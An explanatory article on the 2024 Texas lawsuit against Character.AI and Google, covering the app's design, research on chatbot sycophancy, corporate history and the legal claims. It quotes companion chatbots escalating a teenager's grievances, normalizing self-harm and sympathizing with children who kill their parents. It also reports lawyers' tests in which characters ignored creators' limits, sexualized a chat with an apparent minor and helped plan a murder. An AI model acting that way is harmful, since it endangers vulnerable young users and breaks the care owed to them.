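# A.F. v. Character Technologies: the 2024 Texas lawsuit over Character.AI and two children

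## Character.AI, its founders and Google before the lawsuit

On December 9, 2024, two Texas mothers, identified in court papers only as A.F. and A.R., sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. They also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The mothers alleged that chatbots on the app encouraged A.F.'s autistic 17-year-old son, J.F., to injure himself and presented killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. They also alleged that the app exposed A.R.'s daughter, B.R., to sexualized content from the age of nine. No court or jury decided whether the allegations were true.

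The plaintiffs give their own history of the company in their 126-page *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). A complaint opens a lawsuit and states allegations, not findings. Some of this history is based on newspaper reports, recorded interviews and Alphabet's accounts, but some is based only on "information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but cannot yet prove.

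### How a character works

Character.AI is an app and website on which people chat with invented or imitated personalities, which the company calls characters. A character might be a celebrity, a figure from a game, a therapist or a girlfriend. The service is free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and a few extras. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) cites figures showing that the service had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024 and that the average user spent over an hour a day on it. More than half of the users were 24 or younger.

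Anyone can make a character in about a minute by filling in a form. The form has fields for a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, and a greeting, which is the message that opens every chat. It also has a free-form "definition" field of up to 32,000 characters, which creators mostly use for sample dialogue. The creator then makes the character available to everyone, only to people with a link, or only to themselves.

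The character's lines come from a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of a conversation. The model uses the form and the user's messages as context to generate each reply in the character's voice. The creator writes only the character's greeting. The plaintiffs rely heavily on this point in the complaint because it bears on whether the company can treat the words as somebody else's. They add that creators cannot read other people's chats with their characters, so they cannot check how a character behaves once it is public.

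Screenshots of Character.AI chats may include replies that users have edited, although the app labels these replies "edited." The families' lawyers said that nobody had edited the chat logs they cited, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR report from the week of the filing.

Creators usually seem to contribute little to their characters. Lee and Joseph collected about 2.1 million English-language greetings between July 2024 and January 2025 and found that only 33% of the characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition. For most characters, then, the model had only a name, a tagline and a greeting to work from, and it generated the rest. The sample was not random, because it started with users whose characters were on the home page and spread through the accounts they followed. The most popular characters may well have more detail than the average one.

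### Why the model stays in role and tends to agree

Chatbots stay in role partly because a language model continues the text in front of it. If the conversation includes a jealous boyfriend, his next line is most likely to be jealous too. Companies also want their characters to stay in role. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, describe role-play companions as systems that must keep up a persistent persona, with its own goals and beliefs, throughout a conversation. Character.AI does this with the text that sets up each character, without retraining a model for each one. A character that drops the act to correct its user fails by that standard, even if the user needs correcting. Deng and colleagues think safety should override the persona in such cases.

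Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and amplify what they say. The usual explanation is that it comes from a late stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers tune the chatbot to score well with that second model. If the raters like answers that go along with the user's premise, the second model can learn the rule that "agreement is good," and the tuning amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism.

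Newer evidence suggests that this is at most a partial explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. On every test, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On opinion questions with two possible answers, even models trained only to predict text sided with the user more than 70% of the time.

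*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in human ratings. Context had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details were someone else's. Long personal conversations make up most of the activity on companion apps.

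Whether playing a character makes a chatbot more sycophantic depends on the character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 275 personas to 13 small models. In nine of the models, the more agreeable the persona, the more the model agreed with users. Yet most of the models agreed less when playing a persona than when playing none. One version of Meta's Llama fell from 0.36 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 means constant agreement. A grumpy character can agree with users less than a default assistant does, so the worry is about characters like the sympathetic friend or devoted lover, where staying in role encourages agreement. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), the pursuit of engagement may make sycophancy a lasting trait of these products.

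These experiments explain a tendency but did not test the model that J.F. and B.R. were using. The closest thing to a direct test of the app is *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), in which researchers ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios with two popular romantic characters and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. The simulated users expressed things like hostile aggression and intent to do something risky, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary chats. The test also almost certainly involved a later model than the one the children used.

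### From Google to a startup and back

De Freitas began building a chatbot at Google in 2017, at first alone. Google presented it in early 2020 under the name Meena. Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, then joined the project. "Attention Is All You Need," a 2017 paper he co-wrote, introduced the transformer, the design most large language models now use. Google announced the team's next version, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021. De Freitas and his team had wanted to release Meena to the public, and he and Shazeer later asked to release LaMDA. Google said no both times.

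The reasons for the refusals are a little less clear than the plaintiffs suggest. In the complaint, they attribute both refusals to Google's safety and fairness policies and write that Google thought the technology "too dangerous" to release. Their main source is a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article, but the sentence they quote supports a narrower claim, that executives turned the pair down repeatedly and cited safety and fairness standards in at least one instance. Çelebi (2024), in *Why Google paid $2.7 billion to reclaim its lost AI genius*, also links Shazeer's departure to a refused release. The refusals therefore seem well supported, and safety was at least one of the grounds.

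In the paper describing LaMDA, which lists Shazeer and De Freitas among its authors, Google's researchers warned that people may share personal thoughts with a chatbot that imitates a human even when they know it is a machine. The plaintiffs date the paper to January 2021, but it came out in January 2022, after the two had left Google and eight months before they launched their own product.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in November 2021, according to the complaint, or in October, according to MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal*, and founded Character Technologies. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z that appeared in September 2023, Shazeer said he could not "do anything fun" with language models at Google and wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. The plaintiffs cite this interview but place the remark before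 his departure. Shazeer also said it was very important that the product "kind of feels human" and that making things up was not a problem for it. "What standard do you hold a comic book you're reading to?" he asked. The lawsuit was more or less about whether that standard is right for a character that answers a lonely teenager.

Character.AI opened to the public as a website in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. It ran on models the company had trained from scratch. By December, users had made more than 350,000 characters. In March 2023 the company, which had no revenue, raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by a16z.

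Google became involved again in May 2023, when Character Technologies announced a partnership with Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power. At its annual developer conference, Google said it would provide the infrastructure for training and running the startup's models. Character Technologies launched its mobile app around the same time. Myle Ott, its founding engineer, said in a Google Cloud video that summer that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips.

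Cloud companies routinely rent out computers, and doing so would not by itself make Google responsible for what its customers build. The plaintiffs allege that Google also contributed money, staff and intellectual property. Alphabet's accounts support the claim about money, at least in part. They show that Google held convertible instruments, which are investments that can turn into shares, so it had a financial stake in the startup as well as selling services to it.

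On August 2, 2024, the founders told their staff that they were returning to Google. Alphabet (2024) said in its quarterly report that it paid Character Technologies $2.7 billion in cash, canceled the convertible instruments, took a non-exclusive license to the company's current language model technology and hired some of its employees. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said Shazeer's return was a condition of the deal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*.

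Google did not buy Character.AI, although the plaintiffs describe the deal as a $3 billion acquisition. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reports that most of the staff stayed and that the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. The plaintiffs' figure is also wrong because they count "another $410 million" for intangible assets as a further payment, whereas Alphabet lists $413 million as the value it recorded for intangible assets resulting from the deal.

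But the deal was hardly an ordinary license either, and Alphabet itself reported it under "Business Combinations." By May 2025 the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a formal merger review, Fortune (2025) reported. Character Technologies stopped building its own models from scratch and began adapting open ones, such as Llama. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). The plaintiffs infer from the founders' departure from Google and later return that Google used the startup to get around its own safety rules. Google says the two companies are separate.

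### The age rating

Apple's App Store rated Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up until July 2024, and for ages 17 and up after that. The plaintiffs write that the app stores rated the product as safe for children under 13, but the only children under 13 covered by Apple's rating were 12-year-olds. Character Technologies set its own minimum age at 13, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, so for more than a year Apple rated the app as suitable for 12-year-olds even though the company's rules didn't allow them to use it.

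In practice, neither age limit kept anyone out, because users reported their own ages and the company did not check them. B.R. was nine when she began using the app, below all of these limits. J.F. was 15 when he started. The App Store then rated the app as suitable for children three years younger than him, but he would have been too young for it under the later rating. The company announced an age-checking system only in October 2025, together with a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

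### The first lawsuit

The Texas case was the second of its kind. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida over her 14-year-old son's suicide earlier that year. The boy had spent much of his last weeks talking to a character that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and their conversations touched on suicide. Garcia alleged that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and encouraged him to take his own life. Common Sense Media (2024), which advises parents on children's media, summarized her claim as being about "a predatory AI chatbot" that the company and its founders knowingly marketed to children. In 2025 a judge allowed most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to go ahead.

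The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought both suits. The first page of the Texas complaint carries the Florida case number, presumably left over from the earlier document.

On the day Garcia's Florida suit became public, Character Technologies announced changes meant to make the app safer. If a user brought up self-harm, a notice would now appear with the number of a suicide prevention hotline, and the company promised stronger efforts to keep "sensitive and suggestive content" away from teenagers. Futurism reported that in a later update the company promised a separate model for under-18s with stricter guidelines, a revised disclaimer and a notice after an hour of chatting. By December, users saw a line under the chat box that began "This is an AI and not a real person," and a spokesperson told NPR that the company had a model specifically for teens, according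 to Michigan Public. The Texas families sued about seven weeks after Garcia and called the safety features "illusory and ineffective" in their complaint.

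## What the complaint says happened to the two children, 2023 to 2024

Almost everything publicly known about J.F. and B.R. comes from their mothers and, for J.F., from screenshots of his chats. Both mothers gave their accounts to the lawyers who wrote the complaint, and A.F. also spoke to reporters.

### J.F.'s decline

J.F. lived with his parents and siblings in Upshur County, in East Texas. The plaintiffs describe him before April 2023 as a "typical kid with high functioning autism" who gave hugs, helped around the house and adored his little brother. He had begun to struggle at school just before the pandemic. His parents felt the school was not following his special education plan, and they taught him at home. They say he thrived until around the summer of 2023. The Washington Post's *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024) reports that he had social and emotional difficulties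 that made it harder for him to make friends, a detail the plaintiffs leave out. A.F. told the Post that he trusted the characters because he almost wanted them to be his friends in real life.

J.F.'s parents did not allow him to use social media, and they limited his screen time. They also set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+, but at the time this did not block Character.AI. J.F. downloaded the app around April 2023, when he was 15, and did not tell them.

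Over the next few months, according to the complaint, he almost stopped talking, hid in his room and lost 20 pounds. He had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. When his parents limited his screen time, he would become enraged, scream that they were destroying his life and threaten to report them for child abuse. He tried to run away a few times. That fall he asked to go back to public school, but his parents no longer thought other students would be safe around him. They took him to a psychologist and other therapists, but none of them could say what was wrong. A.F., who was sometimes afraid to be alone with him, began looking into inpatient facilities.

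A.F. thought J.F.'s phone might hold an answer. When she took it in September 2023, he pushed her, and she found nothing in his texts, emails or notes. When she took it again in late October, he punched and kicked her and bit her hand, and someone had to restrain him. Around November 4 she took the phone while he was asleep and found a message in which he was trying to get a younger sibling to download Character.AI. He had attached a screenshot of one of his chats. A.F. does not remember exactly what the screenshot said, only that it was negative about her and her husband. She then opened the app and read his conversations, which she at first thought were with a real person.

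The phone also held photos of injuries J.F. had inflicted on himself. His parents say he had never harmed himself before he used the app. When A.F. asked him about them, he said the app had told him how to do it.

### What the characters wrote

The screenshots come from chats with at least eight characters. Most of the quoted replies are about J.F.'s parents, and many answer a fairly mild complaint from him with a harsher version of it. When he wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree," a character corrected him, calling them "way too protective." Another time, A.F. had promised to buy him an electric pencil sharpener to encourage him to draw, but forgot it at the store. A character named Astolfo told him it was as if his parents were trying to kill his hobbies, and that this would fit their "pattern of ignoring and neglect."

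Another character, posing as a psychologist, told him it was "almost as if your entire childhood has been robbed from you," according to a screenshot quoted in Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims*. One called Bully Xiao insulted his mother. A character modeled on the singer Billie Eilish called him a spoiled kid for putting up with his parents and kept telling him to "just do something about it." A.F. also found chats that cited Bible passages to argue that Christians are sexist and hypocritical. J.F. had regularly attended his church's youth activities, but by the time of the lawsuit he refused to go and said he did not believe in God.

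The plaintiffs write that replies like these were "not a natural result of J.F.'s conversations" but came from the app's design. The two can't be separated so neatly if the cause was sycophancy, which starts from what the user says. Nitasha Tiku, a Washington Post reporter who interviewed A.F., gave that explanation in KERA News' *Texas parents sue after AI chatbot suggests self-harm to child* (2024), saying that the characters often echoed or escalated J.F.'s frustrations. The sharpener chat fits this explanation well, since nothing in the plaintiffs' account of it suggests that J.F. had accused anyone of neglect.

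Several characters also told J.F. that they loved him. One, named Shonie, said it could never express how much it adored him. Another listed the things about him that it called perfect, starting with his stutter. The plaintiffs argue that these messages built up his trust, which made the attacks on his parents persuasive.

Shonie was also the character that brought up self-harm, which the plaintiffs say J.F. had not asked about. It said that it had hurt itself when it was sad, that this had brought a moment of relief, and that it was telling J.F. because it loved him. The plaintiffs' account of the message omits the clause "but I'm glad I stopped," which appears in Futurism's *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*. With that clause, the message does not recommend self-harm, though it is still unfit for a 15-year-old. Tech Justice Law Project (2024)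 said in its press release that chatbots had "instructed and encouraged" J.F. to harm himself. The replies quoted in the complaint treat self-harm as normal and blame his parents for it, but none of them tells him to do it. The evidence that he was instructed is what J.F. told his mother.

According to the complaint, J.F. told a character that he planned to show his injuries to his parents so they could help him. The character answered that they did not "sound like the type of people to care," and J.F. wrote back, "You're right." In other chats, he said it was a miracle that he had a will to live. The plaintiffs say the app never responded to any of these messages with a warning or a referral to professional help.

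The complaint describes most of the sexual material in J.F.'s part of the case in general terms. It sets out only one exchange in detail, in which a character posing as an older sister made a sexual advance and continued after J.F. objected.

Some replies did not encourage self-harm. One character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to "call a hotline or something" first. Bully Xiao unkindly criticized him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. The plaintiffs include both replies and say they were among the few such examples A.F. found. They argue that the app had no consistent safeguard, so the help a distressed boy got depended on which character he was talking to. The examples seem to support that argument, but the families chose which chats to show, so readers can't tell from the complaint how common the better replies were.

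### The message about killing parents

The case became famous because of one message, a character's reply to something J.F. had written about his phone. Popular Science has the fullest transcript. The character exclaimed over "a daily 6 hour window between 8 PM and 1 AM" and asked what he did for the 12 hours when he couldn't use the phone. It then said it was sometimes "not surprised" to read news like "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse." It added that this sort of thing "makes me understand a little bit why it happens," and ended by saying it had "no hope for your parents."

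The plaintiffs' paraphrase is stronger, and its wording varies. The introduction to the complaint says the character "informed" J.F. that murdering his parents "was a reasonable response" to the limits. A later passage says killing them "might be" a reasonable response. The heading over the screenshot says the app "encouraged J.F. to murder his parents."

Many journalists used the strongest version. BBC's *Chatbot 'encouraged teen to kill parents over screen time limit'* and Fox Business' *AI chatbot encouraged teen to kill his parents, lawsuit claims* both used the word "encouraged" in the headline. Duffy's CNN story, *An autistic teen's parents say Character.AI said it was OK to kill them*, presented the message as permission, and Tech.co's *Chatbot Told Our Child to Kill Us, Say Parents in Lawsuit* presented it as an order. Fox Business' headline is stronger than the message, but its quotation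 is weaker because it cuts the line about understanding why it happens and joins the sentences on either side. That line comes closer than any other to excusing the killings.

Other accounts were more careful. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public said the chatbot had "hinted" at killing and had "sympathized" with children who murder their parents. Bloomberg Law's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) said the chatbots "suggested he could" kill his parents. A.F.'s phrase in her *Testimony of A.F.* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee was "understandable response," which is closer to the screenshot than her lawyers' "reasonable."

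The message expresses some sympathy for children who kill abusive parents, then likens J.F.'s parents to those abusive parents because of a rule about his phone. It does not tell him to do anything or call murder reasonable. It is still bad, because a reader who already felt wronged could easily take it as support, especially if another character was urging him to "do something." But that urging came in a separate chat and did not specify what he should do. The plaintiffs put the two close together under the heading about murder, which makes them look more like steps in one argument than they were.

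The plaintiffs write that J.F. had two hours of free time a day, while Futurism reports as fact that his parents limited his screen time to six, which matches the character's message. The message is a poor source because its figures are inconsistent. The window it gives, 8 PM to 1 AM, is five hours, and either five or six hours of use would leave far more than the 12 hours without a phone that it mentions. The character was presumably repeating something J.F. had told it, perhaps garbled, but the transcript starts with the reply, so his own words are missing. The limit may also have changed, because his parents tightened it as his behavior got worse. Whichever figure is right, being allowed to use his phone until 1 AM was not an especially harsh limit that night, but the character treated it as one.

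J.F. was 15 or 16 when he read the character's message, though the complaint and many news stories give his age at the time as 17. He was 15 in April 2023, and his mother found the chats that November. He was 17 when she sued.

### B.R.

The complaint describes B.R.'s experience in eight paragraphs. She lived in Gregg County, next to Upshur County. Her mother, A.R., worked with middle school students and often brought her to after-school youth groups. At one of these, when B.R. was nine and in third grade, a sixth grader showed her Character.AI. She downloaded it on her own device, "presumably registering as a user older than she was," and used it for almost two years. A.R. found out in October 2024, the same month Garcia filed her lawsuit.

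The plaintiffs allege that the app consistently exposed B.R. to "hypersexualized interactions" that were inappropriate for her age, which caused her to develop sexualized behavior prematurely. They also say she became dependent on the app and sought it out whenever she could, even after her mother intervened.

The complaint's account of B.R. includes no screenshots of her chats and quotes no messages. It does not name a character she talked to or describe the alleged behavior. There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting an 11-year-old's privacy, and a complaint does not have to contain all the evidence. Even the length of time she used the app is stated only on information and belief. The allegation is plausible, given that the app did not check ages and that J.F. encountered sexual content on it. But the public has only her mother's account of what happened to B.R., and that account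 has few details.

### Whether the app caused the harm

The plaintiffs say their screenshots are "just a fraction" of what J.F.'s parents found and managed to capture, and that only the defendants have the rest. More may be on J.F.'s iPad, which his parents locked in a safe. He had changed the passcode, refused to unlock the device and said he would destroy it if he got it back. The public therefore sees only excerpts selected first by alarmed parents and then by their lawyers. Such selection is normal for a complaint, but readers can't tell from the excerpts how typical they are or what J.F. wrote before each reply.

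Complete chat logs can change a case like this. In the Florida suit, Fox Business reported, the company's head of trust and safety said that Garcia's son had rewritten some replies to make them explicit. When the family of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, the company answered that his full chats did not match the family's account. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). These were defendants' claims about other children, and J.F.'s full logs might equally have made Character Technologies look worse.

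The families' case for causation rests mainly on timing. They say J.F. had never been violent or hurt himself before he downloaded the app, and that within months he was doing both. A.F. told The Washington Post that the dates of J.F.'s conversations matched changes in his behavior. For example, his relationship with his younger brother worsened after a chatbot told him that his parents loved his siblings more. This is the family's best evidence, because it ties a particular chat to a particular change. But A.F. matched the dates afterwards, while looking for an explanation, and the complaint gives no dates for the chats it quotes.

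In Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025), J.F.'s parents said they had given him the phone six months before he shoved his mother. If they meant the shove of September 2023 or the fight that October, he got the phone at about the same time as the app. A new phone can cause fights and lost sleep even without a chatbot. J.F. was also 15, an age at which anxiety and depression often first appear. He was learning at home and had trouble making friends.

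The boy may also have been becoming ill already, and this may have led him to withdraw from his family and take his anger to the app. Part of the complaint's chronology fits this explanation. It says his parents began limiting his screen time in response to "his increasingly violent behavior and declining mental health," although it also describes earlier limits. If the character's message about killing parents was a reaction to the tighter rules, it came after his decline had started and cannot have caused it.

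Events after November 2023 also leave the cause of his illness unclear. His parents replaced his phone with one that had no apps. Yet in December 2024, as the lawyers were preparing the lawsuit, A.F. had to take him to an emergency room and then an inpatient facility because he had tried to harm himself in front of her younger children. The family believes the app did lasting damage and left him so attached to it that he said he would return to it at the first chance. A skeptic would say that an illness that persists for a year without the app probably had other causes. A.F. said the mental health experts she consulted after finding the chats dismissed them, though few clinicians had probably seen a similar case by 2023.

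The case that the app made J.F.'s illness worse is much stronger than the case that it started the illness. He had decided to show his parents his injuries, but a character told him they wouldn't care, and he agreed. It is hard to see how that reply could have helped him.

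## The claims against Character.AI and Google, and the replies

The families' lawyers set out ten claims, or counts, in the last 20 pages of the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (case No. 2:24-cv-01014). In the complaint, "Google" means both Google and Alphabet.

| Claim | What the families had to show | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability: design defect | The app's design was dangerous and caused the harm, and a safer design was feasible | Character Technologies, Google |
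| Strict product liability: failure to warn | The app carried a danger that called for a warning, and the lack of one caused the harm | All defendants |
| Negligence (two counts: design and warnings) | A reasonable company would have built a safer app or given better warnings | All defendants |
| Negligence per se | The company broke a law that protects children from sexual abuse or solicitation | Character Technologies |
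| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | The company collected data from children under 13 without telling their parents and getting consent | Character Technologies |
| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | False or misleading business practices caused the families losses | All defendants |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants gained from the children's data and could not fairly keep the benefit | All defendants |
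| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct, intentional or reckless, caused severe distress | All defendants |
| Aiding and abetting | Google knew about the others' wrongdoing and gave it substantial help | Google |

The strict liability counts mattered most because the families would not have had to prove that anyone was careless. For the design claim, though, Texas law meant they had to show that a safer design was feasible and would not have substantially impaired the app's usefulness. The plaintiffs proposed about a dozen changes. Some were ordinary, like parental controls, clearer warnings and an easy way to report a bad chat. Others would have changed the characters themselves, which would no longer say "I" or "um," tell stories about themselves or speak in human-sounding voices. The app would also have stopped showing the three dots that suggest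 someone is typing. A character that can't say "I" can hardly play a role, so a court might have seen the changed app as a different product.

The plaintiffs are also inconsistent about two of the simplest options, an adults-only rule and a mandatory subscription fee. They list both among the reasonable alternatives, but in an earlier footnote about such measures they write that they are "not alleging that such measures are reasonable or adequate."

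The failure-to-warn claim looks stronger for J.F. than for B.R. J.F.'s parents had blocked apps rated above 12+, so a 17+ rating in April 2023 would presumably have kept Character.AI off his device. The plaintiffs mention no such block on B.R.'s device. They make the point about J.F. less clear by writing that A.F. relied on the rating "in allowing J.F. to download it," although he downloaded it without telling her.

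The privacy claim, brought under COPPA, could cover only B.R., since J.F. was already 15 when he started using Character.AI. A more basic problem was that Congress left enforcement of COPPA to the Federal Trade Commission and the states, and courts have generally not let families sue under it.

Parts of the complaint seem to have come from the Florida case without much editing. In two counts, the plaintiffs seek "wrongful death damages," though both children were alive. The summary at the front describes a negligence per se claim against both Character Technologies and Google, covering sexual abuse and solicitation, unlicensed therapy, and incitement to violence. The count itself is only against Character Technologies, covers only sexual abuse and solicitation, and does not name the laws the company allegedly broke.

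The families asked for compensation and punitive damages but did not name a sum. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show that they had fixed it. The shutdown would have applied to adults as well, because the company had no reliable way to tell who was a minor. The families also requested "algorithmic disgorgement," the deletion of models trained on improperly obtained data. The request covered any technology derived from that data, so it might have included the models Google licensed in 2024.

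### Who writes a character's lines

Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that others supply, but not for content the services are responsible for creating, even "in part." The plaintiffs argue that Character Technologies is the author of its characters' replies because its model generates everything after the greeting.

This is probably the families' strongest legal argument. The company could answer that creators and users shape the replies too, as J.F. did by complaining about his parents. But the company would still have contributed to those replies. When the families sued, no appeals court had decided how Section 230 applies to text from a language model.

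The plaintiffs also had to show that Character.AI is a product. Courts usually apply product liability to physical things, not to ideas or words. They say the app resembles a physical product because the company distributes identical copies through app stores and people operate it with swipes and taps. They also quote Shazeer calling the business a "product first company," but this is weak evidence because people in software use the word "product" very broadly.

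The two arguments conflict. The families stress that the company wrote the words in order to avoid Section 230, but their product liability claim requires the harm to come from something other than words, and the message about killing parents consists only of words. They try to solve this by tracing the messages back to design decisions, such as training on toxic material, making characters seem human and letting children use the service without checking their ages.

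### The lawyers' tests

The plaintiffs describe tests with three purpose-made characters to show that creators do not control their characters. The tester based one on Beth Dutton, from the television series *Yellowstone*, and wrote in its instructions that she "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone," but the character kissed the user after a few exchanges. "Maggie Lawson" had instructions never to tell stories, but told one as soon as the user asked. "Clean Talker," which was never supposed to curse, listed curse words when asked. In a second chat it hesitated, then gave a few.

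One failure shows that the app did not reliably follow a creator's instructions, but four chats are too few to show how often this happened, and in three of them the user asked for exactly what the instructions ruled out. The tests also can't show why the characters didn't follow their instructions. The plaintiffs blame a decision to make the model helpful, which is plausible, but a model can also lose track of an instruction. Their claim that the creators' control was "illusory" goes too far, because Clean Talker's hesitation suggests that its instructions had some effect. This hardly matters for Section 230, because the company would only have to be a partial author.

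Other tests used accounts posing as minors. On August 15, 2024, a tester signed up with a birth date that made the user exactly 13, and the app recommended characters that included "CEO" and "Step Sis." In the chat with CEO, the tester wrote 80 words, some of them addressed to a father, while the character wrote 4,135 and turned the conversation into a sexual encounter. The app sometimes showed a pop-up notice that the character had produced inappropriate content, but the chat continued. This test is the most damaging in the complaint because the tester did so little to steer the conversation. The app also recommended a "Mental Health Helper" to the same account, a character that claimed to be a real person.

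The law firm ran more tests on November 29, ten days before it filed the suit. A character called "Psychotherapist" claimed to have 14 years' experience and assured a tester posing as a child abuser that it would not report him. Another, called "Serial Killer," spent an hour helping a fictional high school student plan a murder. It also told him to ignore the app's disclaimer and claimed to be "absolutely 1000000% real."

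The testers brought up the crimes themselves in these chats. The results show that the app would go along with an obviously dangerous request weeks after the company had announced new safety measures, but not that characters raised such subjects unprompted. The complaint does not give the total number of tests the lawyers ran. The tests are only indirect evidence of what J.F. encountered, because his parents had found his chats at least seven months before any of the dated tests and the company changed its content filters in July 2024.

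### The case against Google

The plaintiffs argue that Google knew the technology was dangerous, let its inventors develop it elsewhere, supplied the computers and then took the results back. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this theory than for others.

Google's LaMDA paper and its refusals to release the founders' chatbots show that it knew about the general risks. Two of its ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had also co-written a paper that warned of people reading meaning and intent into a model's text. But aiding and abetting requires knowledge of the actual wrongdoing, here that Character.AI was harming children or was defective. The plaintiffs allege on information and belief that by spring 2023 Google had studied the experience of Character.AI's users and knew about the harms, but they cite no Google document that shows this.

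The computing support is well documented because both companies talked about it publicly. The plaintiffs allege on information and belief that it was worth at least tens of millions of dollars, that Google contributed staff and intellectual property, and that the model behind Character.AI began as a Google model. They also write that Google "directed and controlled" the app's design, but they give no source.

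The weakest part is the complaint's allegation that Google and the founders agreed that the two men would leave temporarily, build the product outside Google's safety rules and then bring it back. The plaintiffs make this allegation too on information and belief, and some of their own evidence points the other way. They write that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally encouraged the founders to stay. They also cite reports that Character Technologies looked for partnerships with other big technology companies, which would be odd if it had already promised its work to Google.

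The August 2024 deal is public record, but it does not prove that anyone planned it in 2021. It also came nine months after J.F.'s parents found his chats, so it cannot have contributed to what had already happened to him. B.R. was still using the app when the deal was made, but her mother discovered this about two months later.

Google replied that it and Character Technologies were separate companies and that it had never helped design or manage the startup's model. Its spokesman José Castañeda told NPR that Google takes a "cautious and responsible approach" to AI products, Michigan Public reported. Separate ownership is a good answer to the claim that Google made the app but a poor one to the aiding and abetting claim, since a company can help another commit a wrong without owning it.

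Character Technologies said it did not comment on pending litigation, but it pointed to its limits on what characters could say to teenagers and to its separate model for teenage users, which it introduced only after Garcia had sued. Its legal arguments are much clearer in the Florida case.

### The Florida ruling on speech and products

No judge in Texas ruled on the merits of these claims. The closest test came in Garcia's case, where Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided the defendants' motions to dismiss in an *Order* (2025) dated May 20 and filed the next day. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so Conway made no findings about what the chatbot had done to Garcia's son.

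The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the characters write. They did not argue that chatbots have some of the free speech rights that people have, which is how Bomboy (2025) presented the question in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to.

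The defendants still had to show that the characters' output is speech. They compared the characters to figures in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said they had not explained how the two are alike. She also drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage." Courthouse News reported that she said the company's models "are not speech," which is stronger than what she wrote. The Associated Press report carried by WUFT (2025) kept the qualification.

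For product liability purposes, Conway treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. She added that the harmful chats were possible only because of the alleged defects. The Texas families could have used the same reasoning to connect the message about killing parents to the app's design. Otherwise, the message would count as ideas or expressions, which product liability does not cover.

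Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case. Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the others to proceed, including negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment. The founders kept the right to argue again that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

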